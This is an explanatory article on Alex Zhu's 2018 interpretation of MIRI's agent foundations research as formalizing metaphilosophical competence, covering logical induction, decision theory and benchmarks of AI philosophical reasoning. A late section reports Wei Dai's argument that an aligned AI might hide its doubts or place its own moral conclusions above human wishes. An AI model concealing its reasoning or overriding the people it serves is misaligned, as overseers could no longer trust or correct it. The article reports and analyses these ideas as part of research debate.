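# Agent Foundations as Formalizing Metaphilosophical Competence: Alex Zhu's 2018 Proposal and Andrew Critch's Own View

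## The 2018 post and the research programme it interprets

Agent foundations is a field of research, partly mathematics and partly philosophy, on how an ideal or very capable agent should reason and decide. It began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, as preparation for AI systems more intelligent than people. On 1 April 2018 Alex Zhu, who did not work at MIRI, posted an interpretation of the field of about 400 words on the forum LessWrong, where he writes as zhukeepa. He titled it *My take on agent foundations*, with the subtitle "formalizing metaphilosophical competence". On Zhu's reading, the researchers are trying to define good reasoning exactly, and people who expect them to specify the components of an AI have misunderstood their work. He called the quality they want to define "metaphilosophical competence", by which he meant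 a blend of rationality and skill at both doing philosophy and working out how to do it. He described his view as a set of rough intuitions and noted that he had not discussed it with MIRI.

Alex Zhu wrote the post, and Andrew Critch co-wrote the paper behind its main example. Critch had worked at MIRI. In March 2018, according to MIRI, he became the first research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. He published his own assessment of agent foundations in 2020.

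### MIRI and its agenda

MIRI (2025) says that its main work from 2000 until about 2022 was technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. Zhu interprets the agenda that Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out that December in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. It describes three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals its makers give it, specifying goals worth pursuing, and making sure that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein thought the first challenge offered the most questions on which researchers could make immediate progress. They called it "highly reliable agent designs", and it became known as HRAD in later debates.

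MIRI named its technical research agenda "agent foundations" in July 2016. According to a note added to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the new title was meant to help readers distinguish this agenda from a second one on machine learning. When MIRI announced the second agenda in *New paper* (2016), it said it would give each about half of its research time.

MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting ways with its Agent Foundations team, after its leaders had considered sponsoring the team as an independent group. By December 2025, MIRI was spending most of its effort on public warnings and policy, and did only a small amount of technical alignment research. Others have continued to work on agent foundations. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* index lists new posts and papers up to September 2026, including one on where to go from logical induction, the result Zhu used as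 his example.

### Four problems

Under the heading of highly reliable agent designs, Soares and Fallenstein placed four problems.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about claims that logic already settles but that the reasoner has not yet worked out. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a box containing an elaborate chain-reaction machine. A ball dropped into the box comes out of one of two chutes. Someone who has studied the machine's complete plans may still not know which one, because tracing the chain of levers and pulleys takes too long. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because in its models anyone who knows the plans also knows everything that follows from them. Nearly all practical reasoning involves logical uncertainty. For example, a programmer can have all of her code in front of her and still be unsure what it will do.

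Another problem concerns a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares a man playing a video game with a robot living in the real world. The player is outside the game, which he sees on a screen and controls with buttons, and he could in principle hold every possible version of it in his head. The robot is smaller than its world, so it cannot store a complete model of it, and its own next choice is part of that world. The best formal models of an ideal agent, such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, describe an agent like the player. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI itself, so it could not exist inside any of those environments.

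Decision theory studies which of the available actions is best, and what "available" means. A person offered a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill takes the ten, but Demski and Garrabrant show how an agent with perfect knowledge of its own program can take the five. Suppose the agent searches for a proof of this statement: if it takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof, and otherwise takes the $10. If a proof existed, the agent would take the $5 and get $5, so the first half of the statement would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10, and in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that any statement for which this can be proved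 is itself provable. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

The last problem is trust in a more capable successor, which Soares and Fallenstein call Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge. A chess teacher whose pupil has overtaken her cannot predict the pupil's moves, because if she could, she would play as well herself. Any confidence she has in the pupil must rest on general grounds, such as how the pupil thinks. An AI that designs a better AI would be in the same position, with more at stake. If the AI relies on formal proof, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits the grounds it can use. A consistent and sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so the AI cannot vouch for a successor that uses the same system by proving that their shared reasoning is sound.

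### The reading Zhu rejects

Zhu described a common misconception that MIRI planned to solve the problems under these four headings separately, turn each solution into software and join the pieces into an artificial general intelligence (AGI), with a decision theory module, a logical induction module and so on. He thought that such an approach was "doomed to fail", but he did not say who held the idea and gave no argument for the prediction.

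The text of the agenda supports him on what MIRI intended. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that a general theory of reliable decision-making would be useful "even if it is too idealized to be directly implemented", because designers need it to judge the practical shortcuts that real systems use. Their example was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and replies. The tree is far too large for anyone to build that player, but Shannon's description defines what a practical chess program approximates. Without it, a programmer would find it hard to justify confidence in any rule of thumb.

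The misconception is still understandable. The agenda refers to "agent designs" and to finding an "agent architecture", which sounds like engineering. The researchers also expected some of their results to help people build intelligent systems in general, and thought that real agents might approximate an ideal decision procedure. But they did not propose installing the theories as components.

### The reading he proposes

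Zhu saw agent foundations as "more about providing formal specifications of metaphilosophical competence". A formal specification is a definition exact enough that whether something meets it is a mathematical question. He named two uses for such definitions.

One use is to clarify things that people want to know about a powerful AI but grasp only vaguely. Zhu gave three examples: whether it will fall into epistemic pits, whether its actions have low impact, and whether it will avoid catastrophes. He did not define an epistemic pit, but it is an error that a reasoner's own further reasoning does not correct. A man who is certain that his doctors are lying, and who counts each reassurance as another lie, is in one, and more reassurance only makes him more certain. The agent that picks the five-dollar bill is in a similar position. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, its mistake is stable, and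 neither more learning nor more thought would correct it.

"Low impact" is harder to define than it seems, and Soares and Fallenstein listed the definition among their open problems. An AI cannot avoid affecting the physical world, because its own memory chips are physical. Its makers also cannot simply forbid it to cause large changes, because whatever it does will influence its programmers, who then affect the world in ways that nobody can trace.

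The other use is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. Here Zhu's reading departs still further from the module picture, because he allowed that the system may consist of parts nobody can read, such as deep neural networks. He wrote that such parts make the system harder to inspect, but that people can still make useful formal statements about it. His example was ALBA, a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano for training an AI in rounds, each of which compresses a slow, trusted process into a faster agent. Exact definitions might help guarantee that the faster agents keep the aims of the process they came from.

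The second use requires much more than the first, because verifying a property takes both a definition of it and a proof that a particular system has it. Agent foundations, as Zhu describes it, would supply the definition, but he offers no method for finding the proof when the system is a large neural network.

### The analogy with mathematical proof

Zhu supported the first use with a one-sentence historical analogy. He wrote that the formal definition of proof had significantly advanced people's understanding of logic and of the philosophy of mathematics. Three months later he explained himself more fully in *Another take on agent foundations*, a longer post about reasoning that one could trust on the first attempt.

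Zhu pointed out that mathematicians did superb work for centuries without any formal notion of a correct proof, and gave Newton as an example. They judged an argument by whether it convinced them when they read it, a method that works well but sometimes fails. Zhu had met mathematicians who produced brilliant solutions but were prone to careless errors. He also noted that the *Annals of Mathematics*, the most prestigious journal in the subject, had accepted proofs of both a result and its opposite.

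Under the modern definition, a proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Checking such a list takes no insight, so programs such as Coq can now do it. People can be extremely confident in a proof that has passed, however novel or complicated it is, though they still have to trust the checker and the axioms. The definition also let mathematicians prove theorems about proof itself. Gödel's theorem on consistency, the obstacle to trusting a successor, is one of these, and nobody could have stated it while "proof" meant an argument that satisfies experts.

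The definition did not tell anyone how to find proofs, and most mathematicians kept working much as before. A checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of whether a genius, a student or a neural network produced it, and Zhu wanted definitions of good reasoning that would apply just as widely. He drew the same contrast for AI. People could train a system to reason sensibly about its own place in the world, or about what would happen if it acted differently, without a formal notion of what doing so correctly means, but they would have no guarantee that it would succeed.

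The analogy is weaker as support for verification. A proof is a finite text that a program can check line by line, but whether a program stays out of epistemic pits forever depends on everything it will ever do. Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no general procedure can decide such properties for arbitrary programs, so each system would need its own argument. Subject matter is another limit. Zhu acknowledged that formal verification works in domains that axioms can describe, such as mathematics and software, and that a fuller theory would have to extend it to open-ended projects like building a rocket or making a fortune.

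It is not yet known whether good reasoning can be formally defined, as proof was. Zhu pointed to first-order logic, computation, information and causality as notions that people had formalised over roughly the past century. A commenter objected that this was too optimistic, and that researchers remained very confused about what probabilities even are. Zhu largely agreed, replying that most of his examples came from the early or middle twentieth century and that, at that rate, the rest might take at least another hundred years.

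### The case study and the reception

The April post's one worked example is logical induction, an approach to logical uncertainty that MIRI researchers published in 2016. It consists of a criterion that a reasoner's probabilities should meet, stated in terms of bets against them, and an algorithm that meets it. Zhu thought the algorithm's purpose was to show that the criterion can be met, and that critics who complained that the algorithm needs far too much computing power had misunderstood this. He expected a real aligned AGI's reasoning to meet the criterion but look little like the algorithm. He also made the much stronger claim that meeting the criterion is necessary and sufficient for a reasoner never to get permanently stuck in an epistemic pit.

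The post drew modest attention, with 21 points and six comments in LessWrong's index. It appeared on the last day of the second round of the AI Alignment Prize, which Christiano funded. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018), who ran the prize, received 37 entries and gave Zhu the fifth prize of $1,000 for a group of posts, listing him as unaffiliated. They praised how the posts framed several alignment problems and how much good discussion followed. *My take on agent foundations* was almost certainly one of these posts, since the links recorded beneath it include the prize announcement.

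One commenter on Zhu's post agreed that conceptual clarity was a key motive for MIRI's research but denied that formal verification was one. Another thought "metaphilosophical competence" was a confusing name for what Zhu had in mind, and Zhu conceded that it probably was.

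## What metaphilosophical competence means

Zhu used "metaphilosophical competence" to cover several abilities, which Newcomb's problem helps to distinguish. In this problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a player sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor, who has guessed correctly for 99% of earlier players, whichever choice they made, has already guessed what this player will do. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the guess was that the player would take only that box, and left it empty if the guess was that the player would take both.

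Two strong arguments conflict here. Players who take only the opaque box get $990,000 on average, because 99% of them find the million, while players who take both average $11,000. But the predictor has already finished and the contents can no longer change, so taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the opaque box holds. Evidential decision theory favours taking one box because it ranks actions by what they would indicate about the world. Causal decision theory favours taking both because it counts only what an action would cause.

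### Four abilities

Zhu and his commenters used "rationality" to mean, roughly, the ability to form accurate beliefs and act effectively on them. A rational player judges the predictor's record correctly, gets the arithmetic right and then acts on the conclusion.

Philosophical competence is the ability to reason well about philosophical questions. A player who has it can explain why the two arguments conflict and invent further cases that might show which theory is mistaken.

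Metaphilosophical competence, in the narrow sense, is the ability to reason well about how philosophy should be done. Someone who has it can explain how to settle a dispute like this one, including how much a strong intuition about the boxes should count against an elegant theory. She might also be able to teach the method to a student or program it into a machine.

Zhu uses the term for all three. In the comments under *My take on agent foundations*, he explained that they seemed to him to blur into each other, so anyone with enough of one would have enough of all three. He had first called the combination "rationality", but people complained that the word already had too many meanings.

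The commenter who found the new name confusing also objected that MIRI, in its work on decision theory and logical uncertainty, is trying to answer particular philosophical questions rather than studying how anyone answers them. Suppose MIRI found the correct decision theory and built it into a machine. The machine could choose correctly in Newcomb's problem, but it might be unable to discover such a theory itself or make progress on a question in ethics. The commenter concluded that even if MIRI solved every open problem on its agenda, it still could not create a philosophically competent AI.

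If that is right, agent foundations formalises only part of what Zhu named in his subtitle. In defence, he argued that the parts occur together. Since MIRI's research is mainly about rationality, his argument depends most on the step from rationality to philosophical competence, which he admitted was the least obvious.

### Whether one ability brings the others

Zhu thought that enough metaphilosophical competence in the narrow sense should bring philosophical competence, since a person who knows how to do philosophy can do it. The commenter replied that someone might discover an algorithm for doing philosophy but be unable to run it efficiently. For example, a procedure that takes a thousand years to settle Newcomb's problem would not help her when she has to choose.

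Having a method may not make it easy to use. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, has written about metaphilosophy on LessWrong for years. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he suggests that philosophy is a general way of solving problems that takes a lot of computation, which would explain why its debates seem endless.

Zhu also held the converse, reasoning that metaphilosophy is itself a kind of philosophy. The commenter thought this was more likely true than not, but pointed out that philosophical competence may consist of several separate skills. An excellent decision theorist might have poor judgement about method.

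Zhu went on to say that philosophical competence would let an agent work out what acting rationally means and would cause it to act that way. The commenter accepted the first claim but rejected the second, using as a counterexample a robot from an older LessWrong essay that fires a laser at anything blue. If the robot had a philosophy module connected only to a loudspeaker, it could lecture faultlessly on Newcomb's problem while still firing at blue things.

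The robot is a sound counterexample as long as "competence" means only an ability. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, makes the same distinction for real systems, between being capable of such philosophy and being disposed to do it. He expects that sufficiently advanced AIs will eventually have the capability by default, and he considers disposition the bigger concern.

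### Philosophy as fitting theories to intuitions

Zhu connected rationality to philosophical competence by arguing that philosophy is a special case of science. A scientist looks for a simple hypothesis that fits the data and decides which data points are noise. In philosophy, he wrote, the data are people's intuitions about what a concept should mean, and the hypotheses are definitions or criteria that capture those intuitions. These data are extremely sparse and noisy. A good philosopher therefore needs ordinary scientific skill and the ability to avoid being confused by words.

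One of Zhu's examples was John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, which starts from a few demands on preferences, such as that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water. Anyone who meets all the demands chooses as if maximising expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Zhu treated the demands as data and expected utility maximisation as the hypothesis that fits them. He saw the logical induction criterion similarly, as a hypothesis that fits most of a list of desired properties.

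Zhu also treated the rival moral theories as hypotheses. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total well-being they produce, fits the intuition that it is better to save five people than one. Deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results, fits the intuition that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others. He thought that each theory fits many of people's moral intuitions but that both have significant shortcomings.

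On this view, philosophical progress is as real as scientific progress. Zhu blamed the lack of consensus in philosophy mostly on people being "extremely philosophically confused". He suspected that a sufficiently rational AGI would not get confused in this way and would experience philosophy as a variant of science.

The commenter asked where the intuitions come from. People's intuitions differ, and having good ones seems to be an important part of philosophical competence that rationality does not obviously supply. Two players can reason equally well about Newcomb's problem and still disagree, because one finds it absurd to turn down a sure $1,000 and the other finds it absurd to make the choice that tends to leave people with less money. Expected utility theory does not settle their disagreement, since causal and evidential decision theorists both maximise expected utility but differ over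 which probabilities to use.

The commenter also said that philosophers lack consensus because philosophy has no foundations that everyone agrees on, so anyone can challenge a theory by challenging its assumptions. The commenter added that philosophy has so many hard foundational questions because people in other disciplines leave their hardest ones to philosophers.

This reply exposes a gap in Zhu's account. In his account, the skill of "not being confused by words" covers deciding which intuitions count as data, which are noise, and what it means for a theory to fit. Philosophers spend much of their time arguing about those decisions. If rationality includes making them well, it implies philosophical competence almost by definition, and a formal theory of rationality would have to include a method for making them. Otherwise, rationality does not imply philosophical competence.

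Carlsmith describes philosophy in similar terms but does not share Zhu's confidence that rational thinkers would agree. In his account, philosophers go back and forth between intuitions about cases and explicit theories, revising either until the two are in balance. He thinks people use this method to extend concepts to unfamiliar cases, for example when they ask whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. But he doubts that there is always one correct way to extend a concept, and suspects that parts of the method, especially in ethics, are peculiar to humans. If so, a perfectly rational machine might do philosophy in a way that people would not endorse. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* is closer to Zhu's view. It treats philosophical reasoning as the ability to divide a subject into the right high-level concepts, and proposes to formalise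 the algorithms behind that ability.

### Why the competence would matter for safety

In a companion post, Zhu argued that this competence is inseparable from the problem of aligning AI with human interests. He imagined a button that makes one named person a quadrillion times more powerful, able to think much faster and to overpower the rest of the world. Almost any candidate would have grown up among people and would care about humanity's future, but Zhu would still hesitate to press the button. The person might get stuck in an epistemic pit for a very long time, or forever. They might also do something catastrophic and irreversible, perhaps without realising it, such as building a superintelligence without appreciating the risks.

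Zhu said both were failures of metaphilosophical competence. He wrote that a competent person would work out how to reach true beliefs fairly quickly, make doing so a priority, and see how hard it is to avoid catastrophe under so much uncertainty. This description requires more than correct reasoning. It includes a motive as well as an ability, so the robot with the loudspeaker would not qualify.

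One commenter suggested that people might fear giving someone such power because of the person's values rather than their reasoning. Zhu thought the two could not be separated. For example, a man may be selfish because he believes everyone else is, and his selfishness then leads others to treat him selfishly, which confirms his belief. If he understood this, he might try being generous and find that others were generous in return. Zhu expected extra power to improve most people's reasoning, but often not enough for them to notice traps like this.

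He guessed that fewer than 100 people alive would be more likely than not to avoid irreversible catastrophe, and said he would not be surprised to conclude that there were fewer than ten, or none. He proposed that such estimates explain much of the disagreement about AI safety. People who think many would pass the test should be hopeful about training safe systems with machine learning, while those who think almost nobody would pass should prioritize research like agent foundations.

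Another commenter found Zhu's number implausibly low, arguing that surely more than 1% of people would use such power to let the world go on deliberating as it does now, while taking easy precautions such as preventing nuclear war. Zhu replied that most people would lead the world into a catastrophic epistemic pit, and that if any religious leader gained such power, the whole world would probably stay religious forever. Neither had evidence beyond intuition, and Zhu said he held his view weakly.

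### Dai's questions and a possible conflict

Five years later, in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2023) described how his interests had led him from science to probability theory, then to decision theory, and finally to the question of what philosophers are doing when they produce a decision theory. He asked why virtually nobody else seemed interested in making AI philosophically competent. One person he knew expected the first aligned AGI to create digital copies of human minds, which could then answer the philosophical questions. Another had an unpublished idea for making AI philosophically competent but was too busy to discuss it.

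A commenter who cared about the topic gave three reasons for not working on it. The first was that the concept is "hopelessly broad", because anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem arrives at it. The second was that people reason badly in long abstract chains without feedback from the world, so building a company might teach more philosophy than thinking in isolation. The third was that there may be no correct way to do philosophy. Dai agreed that this was possible and wished more people would study it. Another reader saw the same possibility as a reason to work on the topic, because if philosophy has no right method, people should decide which methods they endorse before they hand the work to AI.

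Steinbauer (2026), in the *News* column of the magazine *Philosophy Now*, reports that technology companies have since become more interested in hiring philosophers for their expertise in ethics, reasoning and AI safety. This demand is broader than the one Dai had in mind.

Dai has also come to think that two things he hoped for, AI alignment and philosophical competence, may conflict. Philosophers have not settled what values are or whether morality is objective, so a competent reasoner should be uncertain about both. If objective moral truths exist, for example, an AI should presumably follow them when they conflict with human wishes, so a philosophically competent AI could not be certain that it ought to serve people. Dai concludes in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* that training an AI to be reliably aligned could suppress or distort its philosophical reasoning.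 The AI might come to deny that objective morality exists, because that belief fits best with obedience, or it might profess uncertainty but never apply it to its own values. It might also keep its doubts and learn to hide them.

The argument assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can affect its behaviour, which Dai thinks is true of present systems. He offers no experiment and says he is unsure how much weight to give the argument. One reader suggested dividing the work among several systems. Some would do philosophical research without any sense of themselves as agents, others would plan on behalf of people, and others would only follow instructions. This would in effect turn the robot with the loudspeaker from a counterexample into a safety measure, and would deliberately separate the abilities that Zhu expected to come together.

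### Whether AI can do philosophy

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a more hopeful case in *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The blogger puts the chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions at about 60%, and argues that evolution did not select for the ability to solve Newcomb's problem, yet it produced a general capacity for reasoning that gives people some philosophical knowledge. On this view, developers who aim directly at philosophical ability should be able to do better. The argument resembles Zhu's step from rationality to philosophical competence, and Bentham's Bulldog sees the same weakness in it, which is that careful reflection may only make a reasoner's beliefs consistent. A reasoner that starts from bad intuitions could then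 stay wrong.

The essay's preferred plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to follow different rules of reasoning, some giving more weight to intuitions and others to simplicity. They would test which rules worked best on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or forecasting, and then ask the best-performing AIs the philosophical questions. The plan depends on those rules also working well for philosophy.

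An early test gave some reason for doubt. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) had experts rate criticisms of philosophical positions and compared their ratings with those of AI models. They used criticisms because it is easier to agree on whether an argument is good than on which position is right. More capable models generally agreed better with the experts, but versions trained to "think" at length did hardly better than versions without it. The researchers' best guess was that developers had trained this kind of thinking mainly on mathematics and programming, and that the skill did not transfer to judging philosophical arguments.

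One item in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this criticism between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, since the premise is only about what someone believes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The experts approved of a different criticism, that the "ought" is hidden in the claim that all her beliefs are true.

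Models have since improved. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined three tests:

| Test | What it measures | Size | Share of index |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Agreement with expert ratings of arguments | 1,461 arguments | 60% |
| ACCoRD | Logical consistency of a model's stated beliefs and preferences | 567 checks | 20% |
| DTBench | Reasoning about problems like Newcomb's | 407 questions | 20% |

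In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 out of 100. The researchers put the practical ceiling at about 91 because experts do not agree perfectly. Scores had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024.

Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 decision theory questions correctly, compared with 40% expected from guessing, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Another 130 questions, which ask about a model's own attitudes, including whether it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, are not scored because they have no objectively correct answers. A model can therefore reason almost perfectly about such problems without settling the dispute between the two theories. The consistency test has a similar limit, since a model with bad starting intuitions could pass it.

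Bentham's Bulldog also describes a ladder in which philosophers grade AIs, those AIs grade better ones, and so on. It works only if each grader can recognise philosophy better than its own. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that the open model Qwen 3.6-27B, before being trained to grade, gave at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of the AI-written criticisms that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower, and to 10% of the equally poor human-written ones. After training on expert ratings, it gave none of them such a high score. The improvement held when the researchers reworded the criticisms, so the model had not simply memorised a style. But the training taught it to agree with the experts, and one of them, Emery Cooper, contributed to nearly all the ratings in the dataset. The result does not show that a grader could judge philosophy beyond the experts' own level.

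Results on producing philosophy are more mixed. Drucker and Mahowald had one copy of a language model repeatedly give counterexamples to a definition and another copy repair it, for 20 concepts. This is close to the theory-fitting that Zhu described, but experts judged many of the counterexamples invalid. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found that even some smaller models reason well about ethics when researchers use better methods to draw out their abilities.

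Some philosophers object to AI-written philosophy whatever its quality. Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, describes a common view among advocates of AI-written philosophy that research exists to accumulate important truths and that how anyone arrives at them does not matter. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that the origin of a text is itself evidence, because readers have more reason to take an argument seriously if a respected colleague worked it out than if the colleague merely approved what a model wrote.

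Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley have organised a more direct test, the first *AI Philosophy Competition*, for original essays written mainly by AI. Entries are due by 31 October 2026. The judges include the philosophers David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

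## Logical induction as the test case

Logical induction is the one worked example in Zhu's April post, so it is the natural test of his idea that researchers can define good reasoning exactly. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) asked what probabilities a reasoner should give to mathematical claims it has not yet had time to prove or refute. They judged the probabilities by what happens when other programs bet against them. In *My take on agent foundations*, Zhu claimed that meeting this standard is necessary and sufficient for never getting permanently stuck in an epistemic pit.

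### How the criterion works

The definition starts with a deductive process, a program that adds to a list of proved statements each day. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. In their standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem provable in at most n characters from Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms for the whole numbers.

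Each day the reasoner also sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. The reasoner must buy and sell shares at the prices it sets.

Traders are programs that bet against these prices. A trader takes the whole history of prices, including today's, as input and outputs its orders. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time it takes to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Its orders must also vary with the prices without sudden jumps.

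On any given day most sentences are still unproved, so nobody can say for certain what a trader's shares are worth. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value them in every way the sentences might turn out that fits what the deductive process has proved so far and obeys the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not". They call the results plausible assessments of the trader's net worth. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed floor but rise without limit. In symbols, the set

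{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W consistent with Dₙ }

is bounded below but not above. Here Tₙ is the trade on day n, Dₙ is the list of statements proved by then, and W is one way the sentences might turn out. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and a market that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

Suppose a market prices one new theorem at 50 cents every day, and the deductive process proves each theorem ten days later, when its price goes to $1. A fast program can write down each day's theorem, so a trader can buy one share of each and keep them all.

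| Day | Spent so far | Theorems proved | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | 0 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 10 | $5 | 0 | −$5 | $5 |
| 11 | $5.50 | 1 | −$4.50 | $5.50 |
| 100 | $50 | 90 | $40 | $50 |
| 1,000 | $500 | 990 | $490 | $500 |

From day 11 on, the trader spends 50 cents a day while one of its older shares becomes certain to be worth $1. The trader is never more than $5 down, and its worst case improves by 50 cents a day forever, so the market fails the criterion. To pass, the market would have to learn that theorems of this kind always turn out true, and price them near $1 on the day they appear.

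Garrabrant and colleagues proved that every logical inductor learns such lessons. If a fast program can generate an endless series of theorems, the inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if its proof takes far longer than n days to find. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy trying to verify the claims of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for stating results without proof. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he could reasonably trust the next one before he could prove it.

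### The algorithm and the list of desired properties

It is not obvious that any market can meet this criterion. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders profit by buying it below 50 cents and by selling it at 50 cents or more, so a trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price. The definition therefore requires each trader's orders to change smoothly with price. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

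The algorithm in the paper sets its prices using the same idea. Each day it combines a growing number of traders into one and searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The limit on this gain shrinks each day, fast enough that the total over all days stays finite.

The algorithm must also limit the traders' losses, because otherwise one trader's losses could offset another's profits. It runs each trader with a range of budgets, stops any version that might lose more than its budget, and gives the versions smaller and smaller weights so that their combined losses stay finite. If some trader could exploit the market, a version with a large enough budget would make unlimited profits, and so would the combined trader. But the combined trader's profits are limited, and every efficiently computable trader eventually joins the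 list, so no such trader can exploit the market.

The algorithm is far too slow to use in practice, because it has to simulate ever more traders and find suitable prices by brute-force search. MIRI announced it as "computable (though inefficient)", and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". It also has no method for selecting which questions are worth thinking about.

Zhu valued the algorithm because it shows that the criterion can be met at all, which he thought raised the criterion above "loose collections of desiderata". The paper lists 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. One is calibration, which means that about 80% of the claims the reasoner considers 80% likely are true. A definition of good reasoning that required all 17 could not be met, because no computable method can have beliefs that become fully consistent in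 the limit and also become certain of every general claim whose instances all turn out true.

The algorithm has the first 12 properties. Garrabrant and colleagues designed it to have only two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that the other ten follow. This is good evidence that the criterion captures an important part of good reasoning. The algorithm lacks three of the remaining five properties, including efficiency, and the paper leaves unclear whether it has the other two.

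### Whether a good reasoner must meet the criterion

Zhu supported his stronger claim with the intuition that any epistemic pit a reasoner is stuck in forever corresponds to a pattern in its prices that a trader could exploit forever. A proof would need a definition of "epistemic pit" that does not already mention traders, and he did not give one.

The 50-cent market shows why the definition matters. It corrects every price within ten days, so it never gets stuck on any particular theorem, but it always underprices new ones. Since Zhu wrote about patterns, he would presumably count this recurring error as a pit.

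Some reasoners fail the criterion without seeming stuck. A fast program can compute the nth digit of π by day n, so traders can bet on that digit with certainty, and a logical inductor must eventually learn to get it right on time. Suppose a woman gives each possible digit a 10% chance until she needs to know it, and only then computes it. Traders could take money from her forever, though she is only saving effort. Zhu did not discuss such cases, but they follow from the definition and count against the claim that meeting the criterion is necessary.

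*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a post that appeared by mid-April 2018, gives a stranger example. A logical inductor's price for each sentence converges over time, and the limiting prices are consistent, with every theorem at $1 and every contradiction at $0. But a reasoner that started with those prices and never changed them would fail the logical induction criterion.

The proof uses an endless series of yes-or-no questions that the axioms do not settle. Ten such questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. Exactly one set is right, so the prices of all the sets add up to $1, and at least one set costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar. A trader can buy at least 1,024 shares in that set for $1. It gains at least $1,023 if the set is right and loses $1 if it is wrong. The next day the trader sells the shares back for the same $1 and repeats the trade with eleven questions.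 It never risks more than $1, but its plausible winnings grow without limit.

The post concludes that the criterion seems too strong, and suggests ignoring winnings that arise only in possibilities with zero probability. The example does not apply directly to a real AI, because no program could produce those final prices. They would reveal whether any given statement is provable, and no program can decide that in general. The example still shows that the criterion restricts how a reasoner's beliefs change as well as where they end up, so it cannot simply mean "free of permanent error".

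### Errors that last a very long time

The claim that the criterion is sufficient has different problems. Zhu said the criterion rules out being stuck "in the limit", but Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their theorems set no bound on how long an inductor takes to learn a pattern.

A change to the 50-cent market shows how slow learning can be. Suppose the deductive process proves day n's theorem on day 2ⁿ. A cautious trader buys one share, waits for the proof and then buys another. It buys on days 1, 2, 4 and 16, and by day 65,536 it has made $2. If it buys again that day, the proof arrives on a day whose number has almost 20,000 digits. This trader would need an absurdly long time to make even $3, but its profits have no upper limit, so the market still fails the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues note that cleverer traders could profit faster.

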